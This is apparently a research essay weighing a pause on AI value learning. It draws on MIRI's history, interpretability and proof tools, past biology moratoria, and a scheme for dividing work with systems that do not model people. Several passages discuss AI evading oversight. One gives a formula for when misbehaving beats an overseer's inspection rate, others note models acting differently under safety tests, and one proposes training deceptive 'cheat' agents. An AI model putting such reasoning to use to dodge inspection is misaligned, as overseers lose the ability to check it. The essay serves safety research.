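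Money was probably not the main obstacle by the end. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020 and received enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser. It also continued other theoretical work, including Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", in which the boundary between an agent and its environment is derived instead of assumed. But in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI concedes that the whole field, "including at MIRI", had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI and Belrose therefore roughly agree about the results but disagree about the remedy, since MIRI now wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

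MIRI had made agent foundations its focus in 2013, so this theory had about seven years before GPT-3. In Soares's model, the longest pieces of work take 25 years, so none of them would be finished in seven. The poor results fit that model, but they would also be expected if the theory were a dead end. Soares gave up on the 2017 programme partly because it was moving too slowly to be ready before AGI. A team with 25 guaranteed years might have continued, and either succeeded or spent many more years on a flawed idea.

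One of several objections from Belrose's readers was that very few people worked on alignment at the time. Another commenter, closer to Belrose's view, would value one year of current progress over ten years of research from before 2018. That comparison does not account for the size of the field. If ten times as many people now work on alignment, a tenfold difference in yearly progress would mean that each person achieves about as much as before. The commenter credited the improvement to having good models to study, but this case does not show how much of it came from the growth of the field instead.

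The period was also not a pause, because companies kept building more capable systems, and alignment researchers did not know which kind would lead to AGI. One reader agreed that the early research was less useful but argued that the reason no longer applies, because most people now expect AGI to come from deep learning, perhaps with modifications. In a pause today, researchers would know roughly what to study and would still have the existing models. Another reader thought that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. Belrose replied that a pause would not literally return research to pure theory but would still lower its quality considerably.

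Theory may also take a long time to prove useful. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, reports Daniel Filan's objection that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described something like the direction alignment research later took. Belrose had also dismissed Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which an AI system helps a person whose preferences it has to learn, citing a review by Shah, who objected to this use of it. Russell's research centre did a lot of the early work on learning from human feedback, and today's chatbots resemble the assistants the theory described. But Shah doubted that the theory had influenced the chatbots much, and so thought the research looked less useful in hindsight.

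Price's equation is a clearer example of a late payoff, since it dates from 1970 and Soubki and colleagues have now applied it to AI training. But nobody planning alignment research could have counted on help from evolutionary biology. A participant in the discussion of *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* sees a real chance that other methods will fail during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, and therefore thinks most people undervalue foundational work. If that is right, the theory's value would not be visible yet.

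Human enhancement had an equally unproductive decade. In 2004 Wei Dai suggested studying intelligence amplification, and he later proposed investing in embryo selection or cloning while others tried to delay AI. Yet a commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalls that almost nobody worked seriously on enhancement between 2011 and 2021. When the commenter said the subject needed people and money, others sometimes assumed MIRI was already working on it. A longer wait would not have helped unless somebody had also organised the work.

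### The years without a wait

From 2019 to 2026 developers did not postpone value learning. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, argues that people who wanted to make AI safe did much of the work of building it. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way for people to oversee systems whose work they could not easily check, and regarded training on human feedback as a first step. OpenAI found that its labellers preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on human feedback to one with 175 billion trained only on example answers. Similar training later helped make ChatGPT easy to use. *What just happened?* concludes that the better forms of oversight that were supposed to follow never came.

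That judgement is harsh, but it shows that research done without waiting can also miss its target. Interpretability and machine-checked proof have a better record.

| Advance | Who produced it | System involved | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing circuits in an image classifier, 2020 | Chris Olah's team at OpenAI | A network trained on labelled photographs | OpenAI's donors and investors |
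| Sparse autoencoders for language models, 2023 | Anthropic and a separate group of researchers | Small models trained only to predict text | Anthropic's investors, and donors |
| Descriptions of activations in words, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude models | Anthropic's investors and customers |
| Lean, from 2013, and its mathematical library, from 2017 | Microsoft Research, then mostly volunteers | Ordinary software | Microsoft, universities and donors |
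| AlphaProof, 2024 | Google DeepMind | A language model that practised writing proofs, with Lean checking them | Google |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, 2026 | Anthropic | General-purpose Claude agents | Anthropic's investors and customers |

Postponing value learning alone would have allowed the first two interpretability advances, because nobody had trained those networks to win people's approval. A ban on all human models would have ruled out both the research on sparse autoencoders in language models and the later work describing activations in words.

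A strict wait would also have made research harder to fund. Anthropic could pay for large experiments because investors expected it to sell AI models, and the wait would have ruled out most of what it sells. Donors and public institutes also paid for interpretability research, so the field would have survived, though probably on a smaller scale.

A wait would have set back machine-checked proof less. Lean predates this period and does not use machine learning. AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned mainly from whether Lean accepted its proofs, without anyone rating them. But it started as a language model, and general-purpose models produced the largest results of 2026. A wait that allowed training on human text would probably still have led to strong provers. No one knows whether a prover could get as far without any human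 text, although programs for chess and Go have.

A wait could still make sense even if it slowed progress on the tools, because value learners would stand still in the meantime. Suppose that value learners start at level 10 on some scale and the tools for checking them start at level 4. Without a wait, the learners gain three levels a year and the tools gain two, so the gap grows from 6 to 16 in ten years. With a wait, the tools gain only one level a year but catch up after six years. These numbers are invented, and the calculation works only if the first learners built after the wait are no stronger than the last ones built before it. The actual record fits the case without a wait fairly well. Interpretability improved a great deal between 2019 and 2026, but it remains far from the detection rates that an inspector of value learners would need, and the models have become far more capable.

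### Whether anyone built AI without human models

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* called for engineering work that did not depend on human models, which meant proposing a concrete approach and then trying it out. Some suitable ideas already existed, including agents that do not resist interruption and ways of measuring a system's side effects. Kumar and Garrabrant also wanted ways to contain AI systems, stop them from exploiting badly written objectives, and make systems with limited tasks more useful. They suggested training AI in virtual worlds, where it would be much less likely to learn about people than from human text and video.

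Researchers have done parts of this. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues tested a measure of side effects in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Their agent lost points whenever an action changed its ability to pursue a second, randomly generated goal. It learned to complete its tasks with less damage to the game world, although it was given no information about what people value. Companies also often contain AI agents by running them in isolated computing environments. But most of those agents are language models, so containment does not make them free of human models.

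DeepMind, where Kumar worked, also tried the virtual worlds. According to *What just happened?*, a small team there spent some time before 2020 developing Gaia, a huge game world where agents would hunt and eat each other and become intelligent much as animals had. Nothing seems to have come of it. The team wanted to build AGI rather than to keep human models out, and other DeepMind researchers were training virtual characters to follow human instructions. Irving then arrived from OpenAI and argued that language already contains much of what people have learned about the world. DeepMind began work on its first large language model in 2020.

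There is no well-known case of a developer combining these parts into a broadly capable human-model-free system. MIRI's 2017 programme involved a lot of engineering outside standard machine learning, but its public descriptions do not show whether it avoided human models. The work that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted has therefore neither succeeded nor clearly failed. Developers moved to language models because those gave faster results, which is weak evidence of what the other route could have achieved with similar funding. Anyone who plans to use powerful human-model-free systems during a wait would still have to build them first, which could take up much of the wait.

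### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some scientists worried that harmless gut bacteria might acquire genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the biochemist Paul Berg put off an experiment of this kind after a colleague objected. In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking for a moratorium until an international conference had assessed the hazards.

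*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that the request covered only two types of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The letter advised caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. Some scientists protested, but all of them complied.

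The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California. Most of the 150 scientists there agreed to resume under strict rules. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, their two basic principles were to plan containment as part of each experiment and to match its strength to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into detailed guidelines by July 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

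The wait produced the agreement on rules, and the safety tool came afterwards. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, left Asilomar expecting to create a suitable strain quickly, but it took him more than a year. He did the work because the new rules would require such a strain, so the wait contributed to the tool.

The most important discovery came later still, when a few years of experience with engineered genes showed that the dangers were minimal. Researchers could not have gained that experience during the moratorium. The guidelines allowed for changes as they learned more. The case is also less informative because the danger was small, so nobody found out how well the containment would have worked against a serious hazard.

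### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It wanted a policy for deciding which of these experiments were worth the risk. The pause affected about twenty projects, some of which soon received exemptions.

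The policy took 38 months. The government paid a consulting firm for a long assessment of risks and benefits, and an advisory board made recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and that December the health department adopted a review process and ended the pause. The pause led directly to the policy, since officials had started the pause and the policy work together and funding could not resume until the policy was in place.

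The pause did not produce a comparable safety tool or settle how dangerous the work was. Experts' estimates of the chance that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic still differed by many orders of magnitude. The pause could not resolve this disagreement because it generated no new data on accidents. The rule did not last. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for another policy. The case is weak evidence about a worldwide wait because it affected only US government funding.

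### Heritable genome editing, since 2015

In January 2015, 18 people met in Napa, California, to discuss CRISPR, which had made editing human embryos much easier. *Trust in Science* (Guttinger, 2017) recounts how scientists then called for a halt to any clinical use that would pass edited genes on to children. They wanted to know whether CRISPR changed only the intended DNA, and whether even a perfectly accurate edit might have unexpected effects. They also wanted public discussion, but set no deadline or safety standard. Laboratory research and the editing of cells that patients do not pass on could continue.

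The wait has now lasted more than eleven years. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to prison. In 2020 an international commission proposed conditions for the first legitimate uses of such editing. In 2025 three organisations in the field of gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, which would at least set a date for reviewing the wait.

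Editing tools have improved in the meantime. David Liu's laboratory at Harvard introduced base editors in 2016, and researchers have developed them largely for treating existing patients. This progress did not result from the restraint on heritable editing, which was only partial and so allowed the work to continue. Egli's later experiments on embryos showed that the newer tools were still not safe enough for pregnancies.

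Guttinger doubts that this wait can succeed in the way Asilomar did. A precautionary ban can end safely only if researchers can study the danger without exposing anyone to it. Airlines once banned personal electronic devices during take-off and landing, for fear that their signals would disturb the aircraft's systems. Manufacturers tested this on the ground in aircraft without passengers, and regulators relaxed the rule. Biologists could similarly study weakened bacteria in a sealed laboratory. Guttinger argues that researchers cannot study heritable editing without exposing people to the danger. Laboratory tests can find unwanted changes in an embryo's DNA, but some effects of an edit may appear only as a person grows up.

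Value learning is somewhere in between, because researchers can safely test weak value learners but not one powerful enough to disregard people's approval.

### Why some waits delivered

| Wait | What people were waiting for | Length | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | An assessment of the hazards and procedures for containing them | 7 months, then 17 more until the NIH guidelines | Rules, followed by weakened bacteria |
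| Gain-of-function research | A policy for reviewing risky experiments | 38 months | A policy that lasted about seven years, but no new safety tool |
| Heritable genome editing | Evidence of safety and public discussion | More than 11 years so far | Better editors from other medical research, but no safe method for embryos |

The two waits that ended each had a definite product. A committee can finish a set of rules even when scientists still disagree about the facts, which partly explains why rules came out of both waits more reliably than tools did. Curtiss's bacteria were an exception, a tool that had to meet a numerical standard a laboratory could test. The proposed test for interpretability is similar because it requires specific rates of detection and false alarms. A demand for "better theory" is closer to the call for more evidence on heritable editing.

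A deadline may also have helped at Asilomar, where the organisers had to present something when the scientists arrived. The other two waits had no comparable deadline. But a deadline can only force decisions that people are able to make. It would not have made Curtiss's bacteria grow faster, and it would not shorten the 25-year pieces of work in Soares's model.

The NIH funded most American research on recombinant DNA and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored its guidelines, so scientists who wanted to do the riskier experiments had a strong reason to help build the safety tool. This suggests correcting the estimate that AI companies would have little reason to fund tools for detecting manipulation during a wait. If they could not sell systems trained on users' ratings until such tools had passed a test, they might pay a great deal for them. But they would also want the test to be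 easy, so somebody else would have to set and run it.

Three cases are far too few to show which of these conditions matters. The recombinant DNA wait had a clear product, a date, a powerful funder and safe access to the thing under study, and any one of these might explain its success. If success means only that a wait produced its rule, two of the three succeeded. Even if the cases were independent and picked at random, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

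These cases are not a random sample, since people remember Asilomar largely because it worked. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on nuclear tests above ground and various bans on genetic engineering. Counting more of these would lower the success rate, although some may not have been waits for a tool. None of the biological cases involved anything that could recognise a safety test and behave differently during it, as some AI models already do.

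## Deciding which work to give a system that does not model people

Proposals to postpone AI value learning assume that systems that do not model people will help researchers build better tools. The tools are meant to make AI systems do what people want, but the systems helping to build them would have almost no information about people. If developers manage to build such a system, they will have to decide which parts of the work it can do.

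### The objection and the toolmaker's reply

STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals Hubinger reviewed in 2020 that "can't be used to do alignment work". It is supposed to be safe because it does not think about people at all, which rules out thinking about how to align AI systems with them. Yudkowsky accepted a similar limitation for the behaviorist genie.

Hubinger also worried that STEM AI could make the world more dangerous, because its inventions might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. For example, cheaper chips would let many more developers train powerful systems, but those developers would be no closer to knowing how to check them.

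One reply is that toolmakers do not have to understand what their tools are for. A lens grinder can make a lens for a biologist without knowing what a cell is, but the biologist has to specify the shape and focal length, which takes some biology. *Thoughts on Human Models* sets a similar requirement for systems without human models. Someone has to turn useful tasks into exact tasks that do not depend on people, and only people or other human-model-free systems may do this.

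The reply therefore works when people can specify a task exactly, but not when specifying it is the hard part. A system that knows nothing about passengers can prove that a signalling program keeps trains apart, but it can't work out what would make a rail network good for the city's residents. Hubinger's claim is about right if "alignment work" means deciding what an aligned system should do, but too strong if it includes every proof and instrument that alignment researchers need.

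How much the system helps depends on how much of the work it can take over. If it does a share f of the work at s times human speed, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose it can do 60% of the work ten times as fast as people. The job then goes about 2.2 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast system could not raise this above 2.5. Handing over 80% of the work at the original speed would raise it to 3.6. Developers may therefore gain more from finding further tasks that the system can safely do than from making it faster.

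### Three questions about each task

Developers can sort the work by asking three questions:

1. Can someone state the task without referring to people?
2. Can someone check the result without relying on people's judgement?
3. Does doing the task teach the system about people?

A suitable task can be stated without referring to people, can be checked without relying on their judgement, and does not teach the system about them. If the task can't be stated without referring to people, the system needs a model of people to understand it. If the check relies on people's judgement, the system may learn to produce results that only look good. If the task teaches the system about people, developers have less reason to trust its later work, even on tasks that have nothing to do with people.

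The questions apply to tasks and not to whole tools, because work on each tool includes both suitable and unsuitable tasks.

| Task | Stated without people? | Checked without people? | Teaches the system about people? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker | Only if the theorem describes people | The system |
| Writing specifications | Yes for brakes, no for residents' interests | Yes for brakes, no for residents' interests | Yes, if it concerns what people want | People, with the system searching for odd cases |
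| Finding circuits | Yes | Yes, by altering the circuit and measuring the effect | Yes in a chatbot, hardly in a chess program | The system, on networks that do not model people |
| Explaining circuits to a reader | No | No | Yes | People |
| Theory of agency | Yes | Yes for theorems, no for definitions | Not directly, but it teaches the system about overseers | Mostly people |
| Protein and genome work | Yes for molecules and cells, no for intelligence | Yes for molecules and cells, no for better judgement | Little, unless it links genes to behaviour | The system, on molecules and cells |
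| Brain scanning | Yes for the scanner | Yes, on animal tissue | A great deal, once it handles a whole human brain | The system, for the scanner only |

Proof search is the clearest case of work to give such a system, because a small program can check each proof. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) explains why choosing the theorems is different. A system that proves a given theorem has an external reward fixed in advance, but one that looks for its own theorems needs some other reward. Rewarding it for reaching anything new works well in a maze but not in mathematics, where only some new statements are interesting. In alignment research, a theorem is interesting if it helps to make AI systems serve people, so people have to choose the theorems.

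A theorem about a value learner includes the learner's world model, which may describe how users react to flattery. Replacing the word "user" with "x" would not remove this information, because the equations would still describe the reaction. Developers should give such theorems to a separate prover that does no other work.

Writing a specification of what residents want fails all three questions, but people can still give a system part of the job. The system could search for the timetable that meets a draft specification while lengthening one district's journeys as much as possible, which is a purely numerical task. A person would then see from the result that a tenth of the city loses 20 minutes a day, and rewrite the specification.

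Some interpretability methods need a model of people and others do not. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models explain themselves to people in conversation. To do this well, a model has to infer what the person knows and where they are confused, as a good teacher does. Without that knowledge it could still explain simple ideas, but only by luck or by saying far too much. A model built to make these inferences fails the third question by design. Methods that trace a network's circuits need no model of the person, and Kim and colleagues think they may be better for detecting deception, because a conversation can miss important behaviour and a deceptive model may not cooperate.

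In genome work, a system could predict how changing one DNA letter alters a protein, and a laboratory could check the prediction in cells. Building a polygenic score for intelligence requires people's test results. The score would teach the system little about manipulating people, since a list of thousands of tiny genetic effects does not describe how anyone reasons. Scores for anxiety or risk-taking would reveal more about how people react. Researchers can calculate all these scores with ordinary statistics, so they would lose little by keeping them away from the system.

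The three questions do not address Hubinger's worry about dangerous inventions. Chip design passes all three, although it would mostly help people build larger AI systems. The terms of a wait therefore also need a rule against work that speeds up AI more than it speeds up the tools.

### Theory of agency

Problems about ideal agents don't involve people, and a computer can check the proofs. In the 2021 debate between Garrabrant and Shah, one participant suggested that reasoning about agents in general might not count as modelling people, yet might be nearly all that AI safety requires. The same participant warned that a system that understood agents might attack whoever was running it, without knowing that they were human.

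A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an overseer inspects a share a of a system's actions. Misbehaving gains the system g if nobody inspects the action and costs it c if somebody does. On average, misbehaving pays when

(1 − a)g > ac, or a < g/(g + c).

If a system gains 1 from a violation that goes uninspected and loses 9 from one that is inspected, it benefits on average from violating whenever the overseer inspects fewer than 10% of actions. Deriving this result takes no psychology, so a system that had derived it for abstract agents would need only an estimate of the real inspection rate to use it against its developers. It might therefore be able to avoid inspection without the knowledge of people it would need to persuade a particular reviewer.

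Garrabrant found reasoning about agents scary, though less so than reasoning about people. Shah thought that anyone trying to exclude the reasoning a system could use to turn on its overseers should probably also exclude general reasoning about agency. The third question should therefore be whether a task teaches the system about anyone who might oversee it, human or not.

A complete ban would be hard to apply. AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, chooses moves by considering its opponent's best replies, so it models an adversary, though only on the board. Garrabrant also worried that any very powerful system might have to reason about agency, whatever its job. For example, a system with limited computing time has to decide how to use it, which is a little like being an agent. Garrabrant hoped a system could do this without representing itself, but was not sure.

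Developers lose less than it seems by keeping this work away from the system. People have been doing agent foundations research without such help, and the second question already rules out giving the system the hardest part, which is choosing the right definitions. Developers could still send individual theorems to a prover as bare formulas, without explaining their purpose. They should erase the prover's memory after each task and keep these proofs out of its later training, because a prover that practised on hundreds of theorems about inspection would get better at reasoning about inspectors.

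### Brain scanning and the tree of people

Hubinger suggested that one way to make STEM AI more useful for alignment is to concentrate on technology that might help, such as whole brain emulation, but added that it is quite unclear whether this is possible or would help much.

The plan that Garrabrant called silly gives an idea of how such a system might be used. Knowing only physical science, the system would turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent a way to scan brains. Emulated people would then run a "literal HCH". HCH is Christiano's name for a tree of people who answer questions by consulting each other, and it stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Asked whether a transit plan is good for a city, the person at the top might ask others about fares, noise and the outer districts, and combine their answers. Each of those people could also consult others.

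The tree grows quickly. If everyone consults ten people and there are six levels below the top, a single question occupies 1,111,111 people, so the plan needs emulations and an enormous computer. In one version, each question comes with a budget, and anyone who delegates part of the question must give that part a smaller budget. People at the bottom have no budget left and must answer by themselves, so the tree cannot grow forever.

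AI researchers have proposed an approximation of the tree that needs less computing power, called iterated amplification. A model is trained to imitate a person who has an earlier version of the model as an assistant, and this is repeated many times. The model's answers should come to resemble the tree's, but it has to learn to imitate people. Garrabrant thought that a tree of actual people would be a lot safer, and that using it instead would require only more computing power and technology. A system without any knowledge of psychology could in principle supply both.

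Others in the discussion doubted the tree would be trustworthy. One thought a conscientious person with such resources might ignore a trivial question, such as whether they like bananas, and send back advice on saving the world instead. Another expected a large tree to fill with ideas that spread because they are catchy, and asked why not have emulated safety researchers work together for a virtual century instead. Hubinger notes that the tree might fail at problems people cannot break into parts, such as those that need a flash of insight.

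Shah gave low odds to the whole approach of avoiding human models, of which the Jupiter plan was only an example. In conversation, Shah guessed that training systems under human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Shah also guessed, with slightly less than 99% confidence, that no one would gain control of the world's future through scientific knowledge alone. Garrabrant argued only that the approach deserved attention because every other plan looked bad too, not that it was likely to succeed. Postponement also requires less of the system than the Jupiter plan does, since the system only has to speed up work on the tools.

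Emulation eventually requires data about human brains, so developers have to decide where the system should stop. One participant described the scanning problem without mentioning people, as getting as much information as possible, apart from heat noise, out of a lump of biochemicals. A system could design a scanner from that description and test it on mouse tissue. It could also learn to trace neurons in images of mouse brains, which would teach it about the shapes of cells.

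By contrast, a system assembling a human emulation would handle data that determine how a particular person thinks. If it adjusted the emulation until the emulation behaved like that person, it would have one of the most detailed human models ever made. People who knew the original person would have to help check the result, and the failed versions might be able to suffer.

A cautious developer would therefore let the system design the scanner but have people assemble the emulation with ordinary software. How much this helps depends on which step is harder. The roundworm's wiring map has not been enough to produce a complete working emulation, so much of the difficulty may lie in the work the system is not allowed to do.

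### Evidence from AlphaFold and AlphaZero

Shah's example of scientific work without human models was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold could do this without modelling why people wanted the structures. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured. In a 2020 contest, the organisers compared its predictions with unpublished structures, and its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

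But AlphaFold worked on an unusually well-prepared problem. Biologists had defined it exactly, spent decades measuring protein structures, and run a prediction contest since 1994. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable for most of their problems. AlphaFold is also specialized, and Shah would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people. Discovering how to reason from scratch seemed to Shah much harder than learning it from people who already can.

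AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, so it is a better test of whether people can learn from a system that does not model them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it liked best with worse ones and recorded the network's activations at each step t, which gave z⁺ₜ for the best continuation and z⁻ₜ for a worse one. They then looked for the simplest direction v for which

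v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

at every step. A direction like this may represent a reason for preferring the plan, and nobody has to label any positions to find it.

Most of these directions were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and this test eliminated 97.6% of them. They then compared the remaining concepts with games by human grandmasters and dropped 27.1% of those because they did not seem new. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both steps.

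Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any explanation, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
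| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Grandmasters described some of the ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

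The results are encouraging but weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and did not change on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, chance alone would produce at least eight rises among ten changes about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than learning the particular concepts. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games would have helped separate these explanations.

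The study also shows how people and a human-model-free system could divide the work. AlphaZero supplied the knowledge but explained nothing. The researchers chose what to teach, and the grandmasters worked out the ideas from examples. AlphaZero was never trained on the comparison with human games. Hubinger's review includes a similar proposal called microscope AI, in which people train a model to make predictions, study its internals to find out what it has learned, and make the decisions themselves. This division of work was possible in chess because the students were among the best players in the world and everyone agreed that AlphaZero was stronger. An alignment researcher who learned a strange new method from a machine would have no such assurance that the method was right.

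The mathematical results of 2026 are far more impressive than chess puzzles, but they are weaker evidence about systems that do not model people, because language models trained on human text produced them. Those models learned definitions, methods of proof and a great deal about how people think from that text.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller but cleaner experiment, in which an agent invents mathematical statements and tries to prove them. The agent is a language model, but it starts with random weights and learns only from axioms and its own attempts. As its proofs improved, it aimed for harder statements that it could still prove. It made progress in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, so proof search can at least start without human text, though how far it can go is unknown.

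Ineffable Intelligence, a company founded by David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, may provide a larger test. Silver has long argued for training AI through trial and error rather than on historical data, according to Fortune (2026). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April and aims to reach superintelligence through trial and error. The company has not promised to keep people out of the training, and trial and error does not guarantee that they will be. Silver and three of the cofounders worked on AlphaStar, a system for the video game StarCraft II that began by imitating human players. Whether the new company's systems learn about people will depend on the worlds it trains them in.

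### How the division of work can fail

Knowledge of people can leak into the system through its data. A database of proteins reflects which diseases people want to cure, and a city map shows where they live. To test for leaks, developers could collect pairs of designs that are equally good by every engineering measure, ask reviewers which design in each pair they prefer, and train a probe to predict these preferences from the system's activations. If the probe is right about new pairs clearly more than half the time, the system contains information about people's tastes. About 150 new pairs would usually be enough to distinguish a probe that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing.

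Finding a familiar idea inside the system is not enough to show a leak. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network contains many human chess concepts even though it never saw a human game. The rules of chess make these concepts useful to any strong player. A search for familiar psychological concepts could also miss a representation of people that takes a form nobody recognises. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another chess network, but only 50–65% in deeper layers.

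The system may also solve the wrong problem. If it is rewarded for finding circuits that accurately reproduce a network's activations, it could keep getting better at this without getting better at exposing hidden aims. To notice this, researchers need a separate measure of the intended task that they never use for training, so they can see whether performance stays the same while the reward rises. For a circuit finder, the measure could be how often inspectors using its results identify the aims of weak value learners. Kim and colleagues recommend similar measures, such as whether a method helps people debug models faster.

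The hardest failure to prevent is a tool that works on game-playing networks but fails on systems that model people. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They used probes to find the network's plans, watched the plans form, and altered them to confirm that the plans controlled its moves. An inspector of value learners needs this kind of evidence. But Bush, Chung and colleagues knew which concepts mattered for planning because the game consists of squares, boxes and walls, and nobody has a similar list of concepts for a conversation.

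The AlphaZero method may also be hard to transfer because it relies on a search that ranks possible continuations, and a chatbot that writes one reply after another does not produce such a ranking. Schut and colleagues suggest that their methods could work on other systems but did not test this. There is some hope because the method does not need human labels, and *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* mentions Collin Burns's argument that such methods should also work on superhuman systems.

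Even a tool that inspected chess programs perfectly would never have had to distinguish helping someone from manipulating them, because a chess program only has an opponent. Researchers could measure how well inspection tools transfer by testing every new one on both game-playing networks and weak value learners. A tool that finds 90% of planted aims in the game-playing networks but 30% in the value learners has not transferred.

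If the terms of the wait forbid new value learners, researchers could build a substitute that does not involve people. In a game for two artificial players, one player could learn what the other believes and either help or mislead it. Researchers would train helpers and cheats with equally good models of their partners, then test whether the tool can tell them apart. This test is much closer than chess to telling a good therapist from a manipulative one. However, a system that studied these players to improve the tool would also learn how one agent deceives another.
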